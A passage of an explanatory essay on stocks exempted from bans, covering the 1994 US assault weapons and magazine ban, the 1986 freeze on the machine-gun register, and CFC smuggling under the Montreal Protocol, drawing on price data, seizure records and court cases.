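Scarcity also raises s by making more repairs worthwhile, as with the exempt coal boilers. To measure this effect for cars, Jacobsen and van Benthem needed changes in used-car prices that were unrelated to repair costs, so they used changes in the price of petrol. When petrol becomes more expensive, fuel-efficient used cars gain value relative to inefficient ones, and the researchers could check whether owners then scrapped fewer of the efficient cars.

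A 1 per cent rise in a used car's value cut its chance of being scrapped by about 0.7 per cent. The American fleet has 289 million vehicles and loses 4.5 per cent of them a year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). If used values rose by 20 per cent, the annual loss would fall to about 4 per cent, and owners would scrap roughly 1.5 million fewer vehicles a year. A ban could raise prices by far more than petrol costs usually do, so the 0.7 per cent estimate may not hold for banned goods.

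Repair depends on parts and skilled labour. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) studies an American machine with 18,688 graphics processors, which stayed important throughout its nearly seven years of use. Keeping it running took three rounds of rework, two of them on the processors' mechanical assembly. Operating conditions also affect how long processors last. The blogger Goedecke points out that those at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air came in, survived better than those higher up. Owners who cannot buy parts can still strip some machines to repair others, which leaves fewer machines but keeps the remaining ones working for longer.

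Passing off adds items that the model does not count. If sellers slip *a* falsely described items into the legacy stock each year, then

next year's stock = s × this year's stock + a

and the stock moves towards a/(1 − s) instead of zero. Take 1,000 old items with s = 0.90. If sellers add 50 fakes a year, the apparent legacy stock settles at 500 and stays there. With s = 0.98, only 20 fakes a year are enough to keep it at 1,000 indefinitely. The more durable the real items are, the fewer false ones it takes to cancel out attrition.

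Finally, an old item may become more useful. A computer, for instance, can do more with a better program. Suppose that each year 10 per cent of old computers disappear and better programs raise the amount of useful work each survivor can do by 20 per cent. After ten years only about 35 per cent of the machines would be left, yet together they could do more than twice as much as the whole stock did at the start. The better programs would not affect the old machines' share of all computing, as long as newer machines gained equally from them.

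## Prices, imports and police records: the US ban of 1994 on assault weapons and large magazines

The guns and magazines that Congress exempted in 1994 are among the best documented legacy stocks. Distributors advertised prices, gun makers reported their output, importers applied for permits, and some police forces logged every gun they seized. None of these records is a direct count of the exempt items, but together they give a fair picture of the supply and of how often criminals used it.

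### What Congress banned and exempted

The law had two parts. The first banned certain semi-automatic guns, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger and load the next round themselves. Congress listed 18 models and variations, plus shotguns with revolving cylinders, and set a test for guns not on the list. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine, for instance, was an assault weapon if it had at least two of five features, such as a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a flash hider. These features have little to do with how a gun fires, so manufacturers could remove them and keep selling nearly the same weapon. Intratec, which made the TEC-9 pistol, sold a legal version called the AB-10, for "after ban", that still took the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines.

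The second part banned magazines and similar devices that hold more than ten rounds. According to *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons And Large Capacity Ammunition Feeding Devices (SAWs and LCAFDs)*, a page of answers from the federal firearms agency (ATF), the law exempted assault weapons that someone lawfully possessed on 13 September 1994, but banned only magazines made after that date. Importers could therefore still add old foreign magazines to the exempt stock, but mostly could not add old foreign rifles, because the government had barred imports of many military-style rifles since 1989. Koper and colleagues estimated that more than 1.5 million weapons and about 25 million magazines were exempt.

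Manufacturers could still make large magazines for the police, the armed forces and export, but they had to mark each new one with a serial number. The statute presumed that a magazine without a number was exempt unless prosecutors proved otherwise, so someone who made an illegal magazine could pass it off as exempt by leaving the number out.

After both parts of the ban expired in September 2004, civilians could buy even the magazines and guns marked for police or government use only.

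### Prices and production

While Congress debated the bill, dealers and collectors speculated that the guns would become valuable. Advertised prices of assault weapons rose by more than 50 per cent during 1994, and manufacturers made more than twice as many as in an average year from 1989 to 1993. The leading makers had produced about half a million in those five years, or roughly 100,000 a year, so the surge probably added about 100,000 extra guns to the stock. The 1994 figures may include some legal versions made after September. Koper and Roth (2002), in *Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets*, found that the extra supply brought prices down within months.

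To follow prices over a longer period, Koper and colleagues used a regression that separates the effect of the year from the effect of the model:

log(price) = constant + model effect + year effect

They adjusted prices for inflation and compared each year with 1994. A year effect of b means that a typical price was (eᵇ − 1) × 100 per cent higher than in 1994, or lower if b is negative. Without the model effects, prices would appear to rise in any year when the data included more of the expensive guns.

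Gun prices came from an annual trade guide, and magazine prices from 1,951 advertisements that a group of distributors placed in the trade paper *Shotgun News* between April 1992 and December 1998. The table shows the regression results as an index with 1993 as 100, along with ATF's count of exempt magazines imported for commercial sale.

| Year | Assault pistols | Assault rifles | Handgun magazines | Rifle magazines | Magazines imported |
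|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1994 | 103 | 116 | 146 | 173 | 67,063 |
| 1995 | 104 | 131 | 227 | 135 | 3,776 |
| 1996 | 102 | 104 | 195 | 154 | 280,425 |
| 1997 | 100 | 104 | 210 | 127 | 99,972 |
| 1998 | 103 | 103 | 179 | 112 | 337,172 |
| 1999 | 101 | 101 | – | – | 3,663,619 |
| 2000 | – | – | – | – | 346,416 |

Assault rifle prices rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995 and were almost back to their old level by 1996. Prices of comparable rifles that the law exempted by name stayed within 4 per cent of their 1994 level, which suggests that the ban caused the jump. However, Colt's rifles accounted for most of the increase, and some smaller brands showed no spike.

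Assault pistol prices barely changed in the annual figures, although the team's earlier study, which used shorter intervals, had found a rise of up to 47 per cent for one brand around the date of the ban. Cheap handguns of the kind that criminals often use fell in price by about 13 per cent between 1994 and 1999, so assault pistols became more expensive relative to these alternatives.

In 1998, handgun magazines still cost nearly 80 per cent more than in 1993. Rifle magazine prices rose in 1994 but had fallen most of the way back by 1998, perhaps because military surplus magazines fit many civilian rifles. Koper and colleagues describe the 1994 rise in rifle magazine prices as "over 40%", but by their coefficient the 1993 price was 42 per cent below the 1994 price, so the rise was 73 per cent.

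After the ban, pistol makers fared worse than rifle makers. Output of assault pistols and their legal versions fell by 80 per cent between 1993–94 and 1996–97, compared with 47 per cent for all handguns, and Intratec went out of business after 1999. Output of AR-15-type rifles, civilian versions of the US military's M-16, fell by 51 per cent over the same period but then more than doubled by 1999–2000. Buyers seem to have accepted rifles without flash hiders and bayonet mounts, which would also help explain why the price of the old ones did not stay high.

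### Magazines from abroad

Importers brought in 4.8 million exempt magazines from 1994 to 2000, about three-quarters of them in 1999. ATF had approved imports of 47.2 million, so about 42 million more might still have been on the way. That figure is probably too high, because importers could request approval for more magazines than they had, to leave room for any they found later.

The mix of imports was roughly what one would expect from the prices. Over two-thirds of the magazines imported in 1999 and 2000 held 11 to 19 rounds, a range that includes nearly all large handgun magazines, which had stayed expensive. The price series ends in December 1998, just before the surge, so it can't show whether the imports lowered prices.

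Importers had to certify that each magazine predated the ban, but Koper and colleagues noted that American officials could hardly know whether this was true. A magazine shows little sign of having spent a few years in a warehouse. A foreign factory making magazines for its own country's army in 1997 had no reason to stamp them with American serial numbers, and any production records would have been abroad. The import figures count certified magazines, and no one can tell from them how many were really made before September 1994.

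### What the police seized

Koper and colleagues collected records from six places to see whether criminals were using fewer assault weapons. They measured these weapons as a share of all guns in each set of records, because gun crime was falling for other reasons, which would have reduced the number of seizures even without the ban. They left out 1994, when prices were unstable.

| Place and guns counted | Share before | Share after | Change |
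|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, all seized guns | 1.88% (1992–93) | 1.25% (1995–2000) | −34% |
| Miami-Dade, all seized guns | 2.53% (1990–93) | 1.71% (1995–2000) | −32% |
| St. Louis, all seized guns | 1.33% (1992–93) | 0.91% (1995–2003) | −32% |
| Boston, guns sent for tracing | 2.16% (1991–93) | 0.6% (2000–02) | −72% |
| Milwaukee, murder cases | 5.91% (1991–93) | 4.91% (1995–98) | −17% |
| Anchorage and other parts of Alaska, serious crimes | 3.57% (1987–93) | 2.13% (1995–2000) | −40% |

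The Milwaukee and Alaska figures are based on only 28 and 24 assault weapons, and neither change is statistically significant. But the share fell in all six places and had not been falling beforehand. Counting the legal versions as assault weapons makes the drop smaller in most places and eliminates it in Milwaukee. Pistols account for most of the decline. The main domestic assault rifles became a larger share of seizures in Miami and St. Louis, though the police often could not tell an old rifle from a legal new one with the same name.

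Nationally, assault weapons fell more steeply, from 5.4 per cent of the guns that police asked ATF to trace in 1992–93 to 1.6 per cent in 2001–02. These figures are less reliable because police forces changed which guns they submitted. Suppose a force seizes 100 guns a year, two of them assault weapons, and requests traces on 20, including one of the two. Assault weapons are then 5 per cent of its traces. If it starts tracing every gun, the figure drops to 2 per cent without any change in crime. Total requests rose more than fivefold between 1991 and 2002, so broader tracing probably explains some of the national decline.

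Koper and colleagues assumed that assault weapons were involved in 2 per cent of gun crimes before the ban and that this share then fell by 40 per cent. On those figures, they estimated that offenders used assault weapons in almost 2,900 fewer murders, robberies and assaults in 2002. The estimate also assumes that offenders committed those crimes with other guns instead.

Before the ban, large magazines were much more common in crime than assault weapons. Guns that had them made up 14 to 26 per cent of crime guns in most of the available samples. In Baltimore, Milwaukee, Louisville and Anchorage, the use of large magazines in crime held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s.

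### Why weapons and magazines diverged

The age of crime guns probably explains part of the difference. ATF found in 17 cities that guns less than three years old made up between 22 and 54 per cent of those that police seized, depending on the suspect's age. When factories stop making a gun, the supply of recently bought ones runs out within a few years, even if most of the older guns still exist. But someone who bought a pistol in 1997 could fit it with a magazine from 1993, so sales of new guns sustained demand for old magazines.

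A magazine was also a small part of the cost of being armed. A TEC-9 sold for about $260 in 1992 and 1993, and distributors advertised large magazines for it at about $16.50. If the price of the magazine doubled, a buyer would need only another $16.50, which a person who can afford the gun will usually pay. Licensed dealers had to keep records of gun sales and, from 1994, check the buyer's background, but no federal rule required them to record magazine sales.

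Imports also added to the supply of magazines, but not of guns. Collectors may have contributed too, since Koper and colleagues presume that many of the assault pistols from the 1994 surge went to people who kept them for their novelty and value.

### Reading the size of a stock from prices and seizures

The two sets of records can easily mislead anyone estimating how many items exist. The production surge increased the number of exempt assault weapons in 1994, and there is no sign that owners destroyed many afterwards. Yet their share of seized guns fell by about a third in most of the cities. The police data do not include guns that stay in collectors' safes.

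Prices do not measure the size of the stock either. In 1997 and 1998, handgun magazines cost about twice as much as in 1993, but they were far from scarce. The study's coders found about 100 advertisements for them per issue, up from about 25 in earlier years. Rifle prices returned to their old level and stayed there, which is better evidence that buyers could find what they wanted, but a stock of either one million or three million might have produced the same result.

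Koper and his colleagues drew wrong conclusions from prices. In their first study, which covered 1994 to 1996, they took high magazine prices as a sign that criminals were using fewer large magazines, but the later police data contradicted this. They also expected that, as assault weapon prices fell, speculators would sell their surplus and criminal use might rise again around 1996. The city data showed no lasting rebound.

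### A failed ban or an unfinished one

Opponents of the ban could point out that after several years it had not reduced the use of large magazines. Koper and colleagues agreed that nobody could clearly credit the ban with any of the recent drop in gun violence. But in 2004 they thought it was too early to judge the ban, because the exempt stock was so large.

By a rough calculation, about 4.6 million magazines would disappear over the ten years of the ban if owners started with 25 million and lost or broke 2 per cent of the remaining stock each year. The 4.8 million imported up to 2000 would have replaced all of them. At a loss rate of 5 per cent, about 10 million would disappear, and the imports would have replaced nearly half. At the lower rate, more time would therefore have helped little unless Congress had also banned imports of old magazines. Koper and colleagues suggested that restricting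 imports might be necessary.

Later data from Virginia give the argument some support. The Washington Post examined state records of guns that police recovered and found that the share with large magazines fell to roughly a tenth in 2004, the year the ban ended, and then rose to roughly a fifth by 2010. This is one state, and other things changed too, but the timing fits the idea that the ban had begun to work late and that its expiry reversed the effect. In a 2018 study of several cities and national sources, Koper and other colleagues found that semi-automatic guns with large magazines had grown by between 33 and 112 per cent as a share of crime guns since the ban expired.

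A smaller stock in criminal hands would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. In *Brief of Professor Gary Kleck and FPC Action Foundation as Amici Curiae*, filed in support of people challenging two current gun bans, the criminologist Gary Kleck contends that studies have not shown magazine bans to reduce violence. He argues that attackers rarely fire enough shots for a larger magazine to matter, and that the pause for reloading is often of no use to bystanders. His first point fits the 2004 study's evidence on ordinary crime fairly well. The study cites research on handgun attacks in one city, where attackers fired more than ten shots in only 3 per cent of gunfire incidents. Those incidents accounted for almost 5 per cent of the gunshot victims, which suggests that even a complete ban could have only a small effect.

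Mass shootings are different because the attacker often fires dozens of rounds. Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway (2019) examined 69 American shootings between 1990 and 2017 in which at least six victims died. The average death toll was 62 per cent higher in attacks with large magazines, and shootings this deadly were more than twice as frequent, relative to population, in states without a magazine ban. This does not prove that the magazines caused the extra deaths, because attackers who intend to kill many people may choose larger magazines, and states that ban them tend to have other strict gun laws. In its 2023 review of gun policy studies, the research organisation RAND rated the evidence that magazine bans reduce mass shootings as limited.

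Guns with large magazines accounted for over 40 per cent of murders of police officers between 2003 and 2014, according to the 2018 study cited in Vermont Legislative Research Service's *Bans on Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines*. The comparable estimate for 1994 was 31 to 41 per cent.

### State exemptions

Since 2004 only state and local laws have restricted these items, and many of them treat old guns more strictly than Congress did. The Vermont researchers counted eleven states, plus the District of Columbia, with bans on assault weapons:

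- The District of Columbia made no exemption for guns that predate its ban.
- California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois and New York let owners keep old guns if they register them, but prohibit transfers. Hawaii's ban covers only pistols.
- Massachusetts and New Jersey require registration and a licence but allow transfers.
- Maryland and Rhode Island require no registration and prohibit transfers. Delaware allows transfers only within the family.
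- Washington requires no registration and allows transfers.

States also differ in how they treat old magazines. For example, Colorado lets people keep them, Oregon does so with some restrictions, and California bans possession.

A ban on transfers should work faster than the federal exemption, because an old gun can no longer lawfully pass to a new owner. Police data from the 1990s allow a small test of this. Maryland banned further transfers of exempt assault pistols from 1994, but assault pistols fell by 35 per cent as a share of seizures in Baltimore, compared with 34 per cent in St. Louis and 40 per cent in Miami, where no such state rule applied. Assault weapons fell most in Boston, and Massachusetts had tightened its rules in 1998. However, the Boston figures also come from later years, so the state law may not be the reason.

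### The case before the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court may soon decide how much of this state legislation survives. On 30 June 2026 it agreed to hear a case about a ban in Cook County, Illinois (*Docket for 25-238*, 2025), and joined it with a challenge to Connecticut's law. Law360's *Justices Will Hear Challenges To Semiautomatic Rifle Bans* describes the question as whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess AR-15-style weapons.

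The Court heard argument on 2 December 2026 and has not yet ruled. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) reported that the justices seemed closely divided, while ABC News' *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026) reported that they seemed likely to reject the bans.

Federal appeals courts have split over both guns and magazines. In July 2026 the Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's bans on both, a week after another appeals court had upheld Illinois's ban on semi-automatic weapons. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court rules that New Jersey's assault weapons ban is unconstitutional* (2026), no federal appeals court had struck down such a state ban before. The Ninth Circuit again upheld California's magazine ban in 2025, and the owners have separately asked the Supreme Court to review that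 decision.

If the Court finds a right to own AR-15s, states will have little use for cut-off dates on those rifles, since old and new ones will both be legal. The Court could still uphold bans on large magazines. In his brief, Kleck opposes both kinds of ban but urges the justices to treat magazines as a separate legal issue, because the same rifle accepts a magazine of ten rounds or thirty.

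## A closed register: US machine guns since 1986

Federal law presumed that a large magazine without a serial number was exempt, but it treats a machine gun missing from the government's register as contraband, whatever its age. Possessing one can bring ten years in prison.

US law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot per trigger pull. Congress first regulated private ownership in the National Firearms Act of 1934. The Attorney General, Homer Cummings, thought a ban might be unconstitutional and proposed a tax instead. According to *Threat to American Freedom* (Williams, 2026), a history by an opponent of the law, Cummings suggested $200 for each transfer because a Thompson submachine gun cost that much. Average income was then about $400 a year. The tax on machine guns is still $200.

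The Act also set up the register. As the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration* (2007) explains, ATF must approve every sale, gift or bequest before it happens. A private buyer submits fingerprints, and ATF checks for a criminal record and for compliance with state law. The new owner must keep the approved form as proof. In 2004, ATF took an average of 81 days to approve a private transfer. By October 2026, the average for individuals who applied online was four days, according to ATF's *Current Processing Times* (2026).

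In 1968 Congress offered a 30-day amnesty, ending on 1 December, for people to register guns they already had. After that, only manufacturers, importers and approved makers could register a weapon, so an owner who had missed the amnesty could no longer make a wartime souvenir legal.

New machine guns could be added to the register until 19 May 1986. An earlier bill would have banned private possession and bought back existing guns, but lawmakers dropped that plan. On 10 April 1986 Representative William Hughes proposed freezing the register instead, and President Reagan signed the freeze into law 39 days later. The federal rule in eCFR's *Transfer and possession of machine guns* lets people keep the guns they lawfully had before the freeze and sell them with ATF's approval. ATF must refuse applications for newer guns, except those meant for governments, for export or for dealers who demonstrate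 them to government buyers.

### What the published totals include

The register therefore covers many guns that private citizens cannot buy. The guns they can buy, called transferable guns, all date from before the freeze. Dealers also hold sales samples, and police forces and other agencies have their own guns. The Truth About Guns, a gun news site, published separate figures for these categories that ATF released in February 2016. They show 175,977 transferable guns (36 per cent of the total), 17,020 older dealers' samples and 297,667 restricted newer guns.

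Writers often treat the number of registered machine guns as a measure of private ownership. For example, Shooting Illustrated's *Old Dominion Leads Country in Machine Gun Ownership* (2012) ranked the states by their registered guns, about 500,000 in total.

The gap has since widened. ATF's *Data & Statistics* lists about 2,382,403 registered machine guns for June 2025, of which about 234,718, or a tenth, were transferable. The total includes guns that have left the country, because their records stay in the register.

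### How fast the transferable guns disappear

*182,619*, Brown's 2010 column in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, takes its title from the number of transferable machine guns that ATF staff counted in November 2007. The column also gives an estimate for 1986.

| Date | Transferable guns | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 1986 | about 250,000 | Estimate without a stated source (Brown) |
| November 2007 | 182,619 | Count by ATF staff (Brown) |
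| February 2016 | 175,977 | ATF reply to a records request (The Truth About Guns) |
| June 2025 | about 234,718 | Published by ATF, with warnings |

The fall from 250,000 to 182,619 took 21.5 years. At a constant rate, that is a loss of about 1.5 per cent a year:

(182,619 ÷ 250,000)^(1/21.5) ≈ 0.985

This rate depends heavily on the starting estimate. If there were 220,000 guns in 1986, the loss was only 0.9 per cent a year.

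The later counts cast more doubt on the higher loss rate. Between 2007 and 2016 the number of guns fell by less than 0.5 per cent a year. It then rose by nearly 59,000, although the law allows no new guns to be added. ATF warns that the 2025 figure may include guns that no longer work, are held by government bodies or are abroad, so the earlier counts may have left some of these out. Taken at face value, the 1986 and 2025 figures imply a loss of 0.16 per cent a year. At that rate, half the guns would last more than 400 years, compared with 47 years at the higher rate.

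### Errors in the register

The inspector general's 2007 audit helps explain why counting is hard. When ATF inspectors visit a dealer, they compare the stock with a list printed from the register. Of 299 inspectors who answered a survey, 139 said the list did not match the stock always or most of the time. The error was in the register always or most of the time according to 133 inspectors, while only six said the dealer was at fault most of the time.

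Some errors came from the software. If a clerk entered a different barrel length for a gun, the database could split its record in two. If a buyer cancelled a purchase after ATF had approved it, printed lists could still name that person as the owner. A search could also miss records from before 1997, because they had blanks in fields that ATF added later.

By contrast, all 27 ATF special agents whom the auditors interviewed believed they got accurate answers when they asked about particular guns during criminal investigations. For these requests, staff search under every variation of the name and serial number and read the results themselves. They cannot do that for every gun in the country, so a count relies on a single search across all the records, in which a split record may add a gun that does not exist.

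The auditors found no case of an error leading to a wrongful seizure or prosecution, and neither ATF nor the owners' trade association could name one. If an owner can produce the approved form, ATF assumes that the register is wrong and corrects it. But mistakes did cost some people money. One dealer paid a police force $10,000 for a machine gun after ATF wrongly approved the sale. When ATF reversed its decision, the dealer had to give up the gun, and the police could not afford a refund.

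The survey is nearly twenty years old and covers dealers' stocks of all the weapons in the register, so it does not give an error rate for privately owned machine guns.

### Prices and the owner's incentives

Machine gun prices are less well documented than those of ammunition magazines. Guns & Ammo's *Machine Guns* (2020) valued an automatic Colt AR-15 from before the freeze at more than $25,000, priced one M16A2 at $35,000, and said some belt-fed guns fetched six figures. These are the publication's valuations, not auction records, and they cover only one year, so they cannot show a trend. For a rough comparison, the $200 Thompson of 1934 would cost about $5,000 in 2026 money.

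Prices depend on the economy as well as on scarcity. Brown wrote in 2010 that the weak economy had produced many good deals for buyers with cash.

A broken $25,000 machine gun is worth repairing, while a broken $16 magazine would be thrown away. The gun's owner also has good reason to lock it up and keep its papers safe, because nobody can sell it legally without ATF's approval. Most of its resale value depends on the registration, so an honest owner who wants to sell will report the transfer, whereas the owner of an old magazine gained nothing by telling the authorities about it. An owner whose gun is stolen has a similar reason to report the theft, because the register would otherwise still link them to the gun.

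These incentives fail when the holder does not know what the guns are worth. Brown describes a widow who asked ATF to collect and destroy her late husband's nearly 100 transferable guns. At $10,000 each, they would be worth almost $1 million.

High prices also give owners a financial interest in the freeze. Guns & Ammo, which wants Congress to repeal it, asked whether collectors would risk devaluing their investments. Collectors are in much the same position as established firms that welcome strict standards for new power plants.

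### Crime and conversion devices

Registered machine guns seem to be used very rarely in serious crime. Guns & Ammo counted two homicides with legally owned machine guns since 1934. In one, an Ohio police officer murdered an informant in 1988. Few details are available about the other, from 1992. The magazine gave no source, and it was arguing for repeal. But even if it missed several cases, the number would be far smaller than the 1,280 machine guns that ATF seized in 2006, some of which were registered guns that inspectors took from dealers.

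The more pressing problem is illegal conversion devices, small parts that make an ordinary pistol or rifle fire automatically. Federal law treats the part itself as a machine gun. In the Tenth Circuit case *United States v. Morgan* (2025), prosecutors had charged a man with one offence for an automatic rifle and another for an unattached pistol conversion device. ATF reported taking in 5,454 conversion devices between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years. Greater police attention may explain part of that rise.

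These devices are new supply that never enters the register. Their sellers do not need to pass them off as old, because the buyers do not intend to seek ATF's approval. In May 2023 a Texan named Jamaion Wilson paid $300 for a gun that turned out to be fake, then shot the seller dead with a converted pistol. *Appendix* (Hawkins and Itoh, 2026) reprints the appeal court's account of the case. A freeze on registered guns could hardly have prevented this killing, because Wilson did not use a registered gun.

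### Did the freeze work?

The rarity of crime with registered guns is weak evidence that the freeze reduced crime. Owners had been registering their guns, paying the tax and waiting for approval for 52 years before 1986, and Guns & Ammo lists no homicide from that period, so the older rules may explain most of the rarity. The buyers are also unusual, since people who send their fingerprints to the government and spend $25,000 on a collector's item would probably commit few crimes with any gun.

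The evidence that the freeze kept the number of guns down is better. Silencers and short-barrelled rifles are in the same register, but Congress never froze them. Their buyers went through the same approval process and, until January 2026, paid the same $200 tax. Registered silencers increased almost fiftyfold, from 150,364 in November 2006 to 7,471,189 in November 2026, and short-barrelled rifles increased 39-fold, from 33,518 to 1,310,127. These totals include dealers' stock, and demand for machine guns might have grown much more slowly. But even a fivefold rise from the 2007 count would have put more than 900,000 machine guns on the private market.

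It is harder to say whether those extra guns would have led to more deaths. They would have been much cheaper, so their buyers might have resembled ordinary gun owners more than today's collectors do. Thieves would also have had more of them to steal.

### Objections and court cases

Williams objects that criminals ignore registration, so the burden falls on people who obey the law, and that the government can use a register to identify whom to disarm. Williams also complains that owners cannot replace lost or destroyed guns. Wilson's case fits the point about criminals, but the good record of registered owners may be partly due to the checks. The gun-control group Everytown (2026) defends the 1934 Act as protection against especially dangerous weapons that are easy to conceal.

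The main question in court is whether the Second Amendment protects machine guns. The Supreme Court has said that the amendment does not cover "dangerous and unusual weapons", so the number of machine guns in private hands matters legally. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the freeze is one reason machine guns are unusual.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the freeze in Hollis v. Lynch (Southwick, 2016), rejecting a challenge by a man who wanted to make a new machine gun. The court relied partly on the count of 175,977 machine guns. Wilson later argued that the true number was about 740,000. In January 2026 a panel of the same court called the larger figure misleading because it included guns that belonged to police forces and their suppliers.

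Judge Don Willett wrote the January opinion. In April the full Fifth Circuit voted 10 to 7 against rehearing the case (*United States v. Wilson*, 2026). Willett voted with the majority but doubted that machine guns were unusual when "millions" were registered, citing ATF's total of 2.38 million. That total includes the kinds of government and dealers' guns he had excluded in January.

The freeze has so far survived in the appeals courts. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in Morgan, and Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban, Silencer Registration Requirements* (2026) reports a similar ruling on 1 September 2026. But the margin is narrowing in the Fifth Circuit, where the full court declined by one vote to hear another challenge, as Edwards's *A Single Vote Keeps a Major Challenge to the Machine Gun Ban* (2026) reported in November. Wilson has asked the Supreme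 Court to take his case, or at least to hold it until it decides the AR-15 cases.

Part of the 1934 Act lapsed in August 2026 after a ruling by a federal judge in Texas, making silencers easier to buy, according to *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (Diaz, 2026). Gun groups argue that Congress lost its constitutional basis for registering silencers and short-barrelled guns when it abolished the tax on them. That argument does not apply to machine guns, which Congress still taxes, and the freeze is in a different statute. If a court struck down only the freeze, new machine guns could be registered under the old checks, and the existing ones would probably lose much of their value.

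## Customs cases and air measurements: CFCs for old equipment under the Montreal Protocol

CFCs are gases, so governments could not track them by serial number the way ATF tracks machine guns. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, aimed to end production but let owners keep and refill their old equipment. The evidence on how this arrangement worked comes mainly from smuggling cases and measurements of the air.

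### What the treaty banned and what stayed lawful

Rich and developing countries had different deadlines. *Unfinished Business* (Clark and Newman, 2001), a report for the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, lists them as they stood after several amendments.

| Step | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on consumption | July 1989, at the 1986 level | July 1999, at the 1995–97 average |
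| Partial cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| Full phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

For more than a decade, factories in China and India could therefore legally make a gas that American factories could no longer make for ordinary use in the United States.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995) let people keep using CFCs after the American deadline if companies had made or imported them under quota before 1996. Repair shops could also buy recycled gas, recovered from equipment and cleaned, or reclaimed gas, purified to the industry standard by a specialist plant. New production continued for a few purposes, including asthma inhalers and exports to developing countries.

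Car air conditioners accounted for much of the demand for refills. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported in 1997 that 130 million American cars still used CFCs, while the Associated Press put the number at 80 million that January, and neither explained its count. Officials expected stockpiles and recycled gas to supply these cars for a while, after which their owners would have to switch to another coolant.

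The treaty's accounting favoured recycled gas. The text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and does not count recycled gas as production. The American regulations in the eCFR also leave used gas out of consumption. If a company imported 100 tonnes of new CFCs in 1996, it added 100 tonnes to American consumption, and the import was illegal without a special exemption. Importing the same amount of used gas added nothing. This gave companies a reason to recover old gas instead of releasing it, but importers could also make an illegal shipment look legal by describing new gas as used.

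### Why smuggling paid

CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market, according to the Associated Press. Part of this gap came from a federal tax that also covered dealers' existing stocks. Congress introduced the tax in 1990 at $1.37 a pound. By 1995 it was $5.35 and due to rise by 45 cents a year. A 30-pound tank then sold for about $250, of which about $160 was tax. The tax gave owners a reason to replace old equipment, but it also increased the profit from avoiding it.

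Recycled gas was exempt from the tax only if it came from equipment or storage in the United States. In the one court case on this point, a federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that gas recovered from machinery in China did not qualify (Welch 2017, *HFC Smuggling*). An importer who passed off new foreign gas as recycled could therefore get around the import limit but still owed the tax.

Impurities suggest that a gas has been used, but reclaimed gas can be as pure as new gas, so inspectors had to rely largely on paperwork. Smugglers falsely described new gas as recycled, as a different, legal refrigerant, or as cargo bound for another country.

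### The prosecutions

The US Customs Service began its main investigation, Operation Cool Breeze, in the mid-1990s and focused on Miami. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) reports that most of the illegal gas came from Russia through European brokers, with papers listing Latin America or the Caribbean as its destination. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes and falsely reported that it had re-exported the gas. A court sentenced its manager to five years in prison.

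EPA's *Ozone-Depleting Substances on the Black Market* describes a similarly large case. The president of a Florida refrigerant distributor admitted illegally importing over 8 million pounds (about 3,600 tonnes). He received 37 months in prison and forfeited more than $13 million, and the court fined his company over $37 million.

The shipping company used false transit papers to get its gas into the country, so it did not need to claim that the gas was old. In a 1995 proposal, EPA called such shipments "a large and common loophole". The exemption for old equipment mattered more after the gas arrived, because shops could lawfully sell CFCs from before 1996 and a customer had no reason to be surprised by a tank of CFC-12 on the shelf.

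The main European case did depend on passing off new chemicals as recycled. Over three years, the German company Taifun imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons, related chemicals used in firefighting, from China. It told buyers the material was recycled from German military stockpiles. A Belgian customer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested. The tests found no impurities, which was inconsistent with recycled material, and the customer told the authorities.

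The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China at the time and sold for $35 in the EU as "recycled" gas. If Taifun bought and sold all its CFCs at those prices, it made about $21 million before expenses. In 2001 a court gave Taifun's director a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000.

American courts were tougher, at least in the largest cases. From 1998 to mid-2003, 119 defendants were convicted of smuggling ozone-depleting chemicals. Their prison terms totaled 76 years, an average of about eight months each, and the authorities seized 900 tonnes of the chemicals.

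### How much gas did smugglers move?

Estimates from the 1990s cover different places and periods, and most came without a published method.

| Area and period | Estimate | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994–95 | 7,500–15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 | US authorities | Environmental Investigation Agency |
| United States, 1996 | 20 million pounds (about 9,100 tonnes) | US officials | Associated Press |
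| Europe, 1995 | 8,000 tonnes | Sales minus legal supply | Down To Earth |
| Europe, 1996 | 6,500 tonnes | Sales minus legal supply | Down To Earth |
| Europe, mid-1990s | 10,000–20,000 tonnes a year | Industry analysts | Environmental Investigation Agency |
| World, mid-1990s | 20,000 tonnes a year | Campaign group's estimate, all ozone-depleting chemicals | Clark and Newman |
| World, about 1997 | 30,000 tonnes a year | Press report, with Russia as the main source | Down To Earth |

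The figures for Europe in 1995 and 1996 have the clearest method. They came from the Dehon Group, which had about a third of the European CFC business and estimated total sales from its own. It put 1995 sales at 14,000 tonnes. Stockpiles could account for 5,000 tonnes and recycling for 1,000, which left 8,000 tonnes without a legal source.

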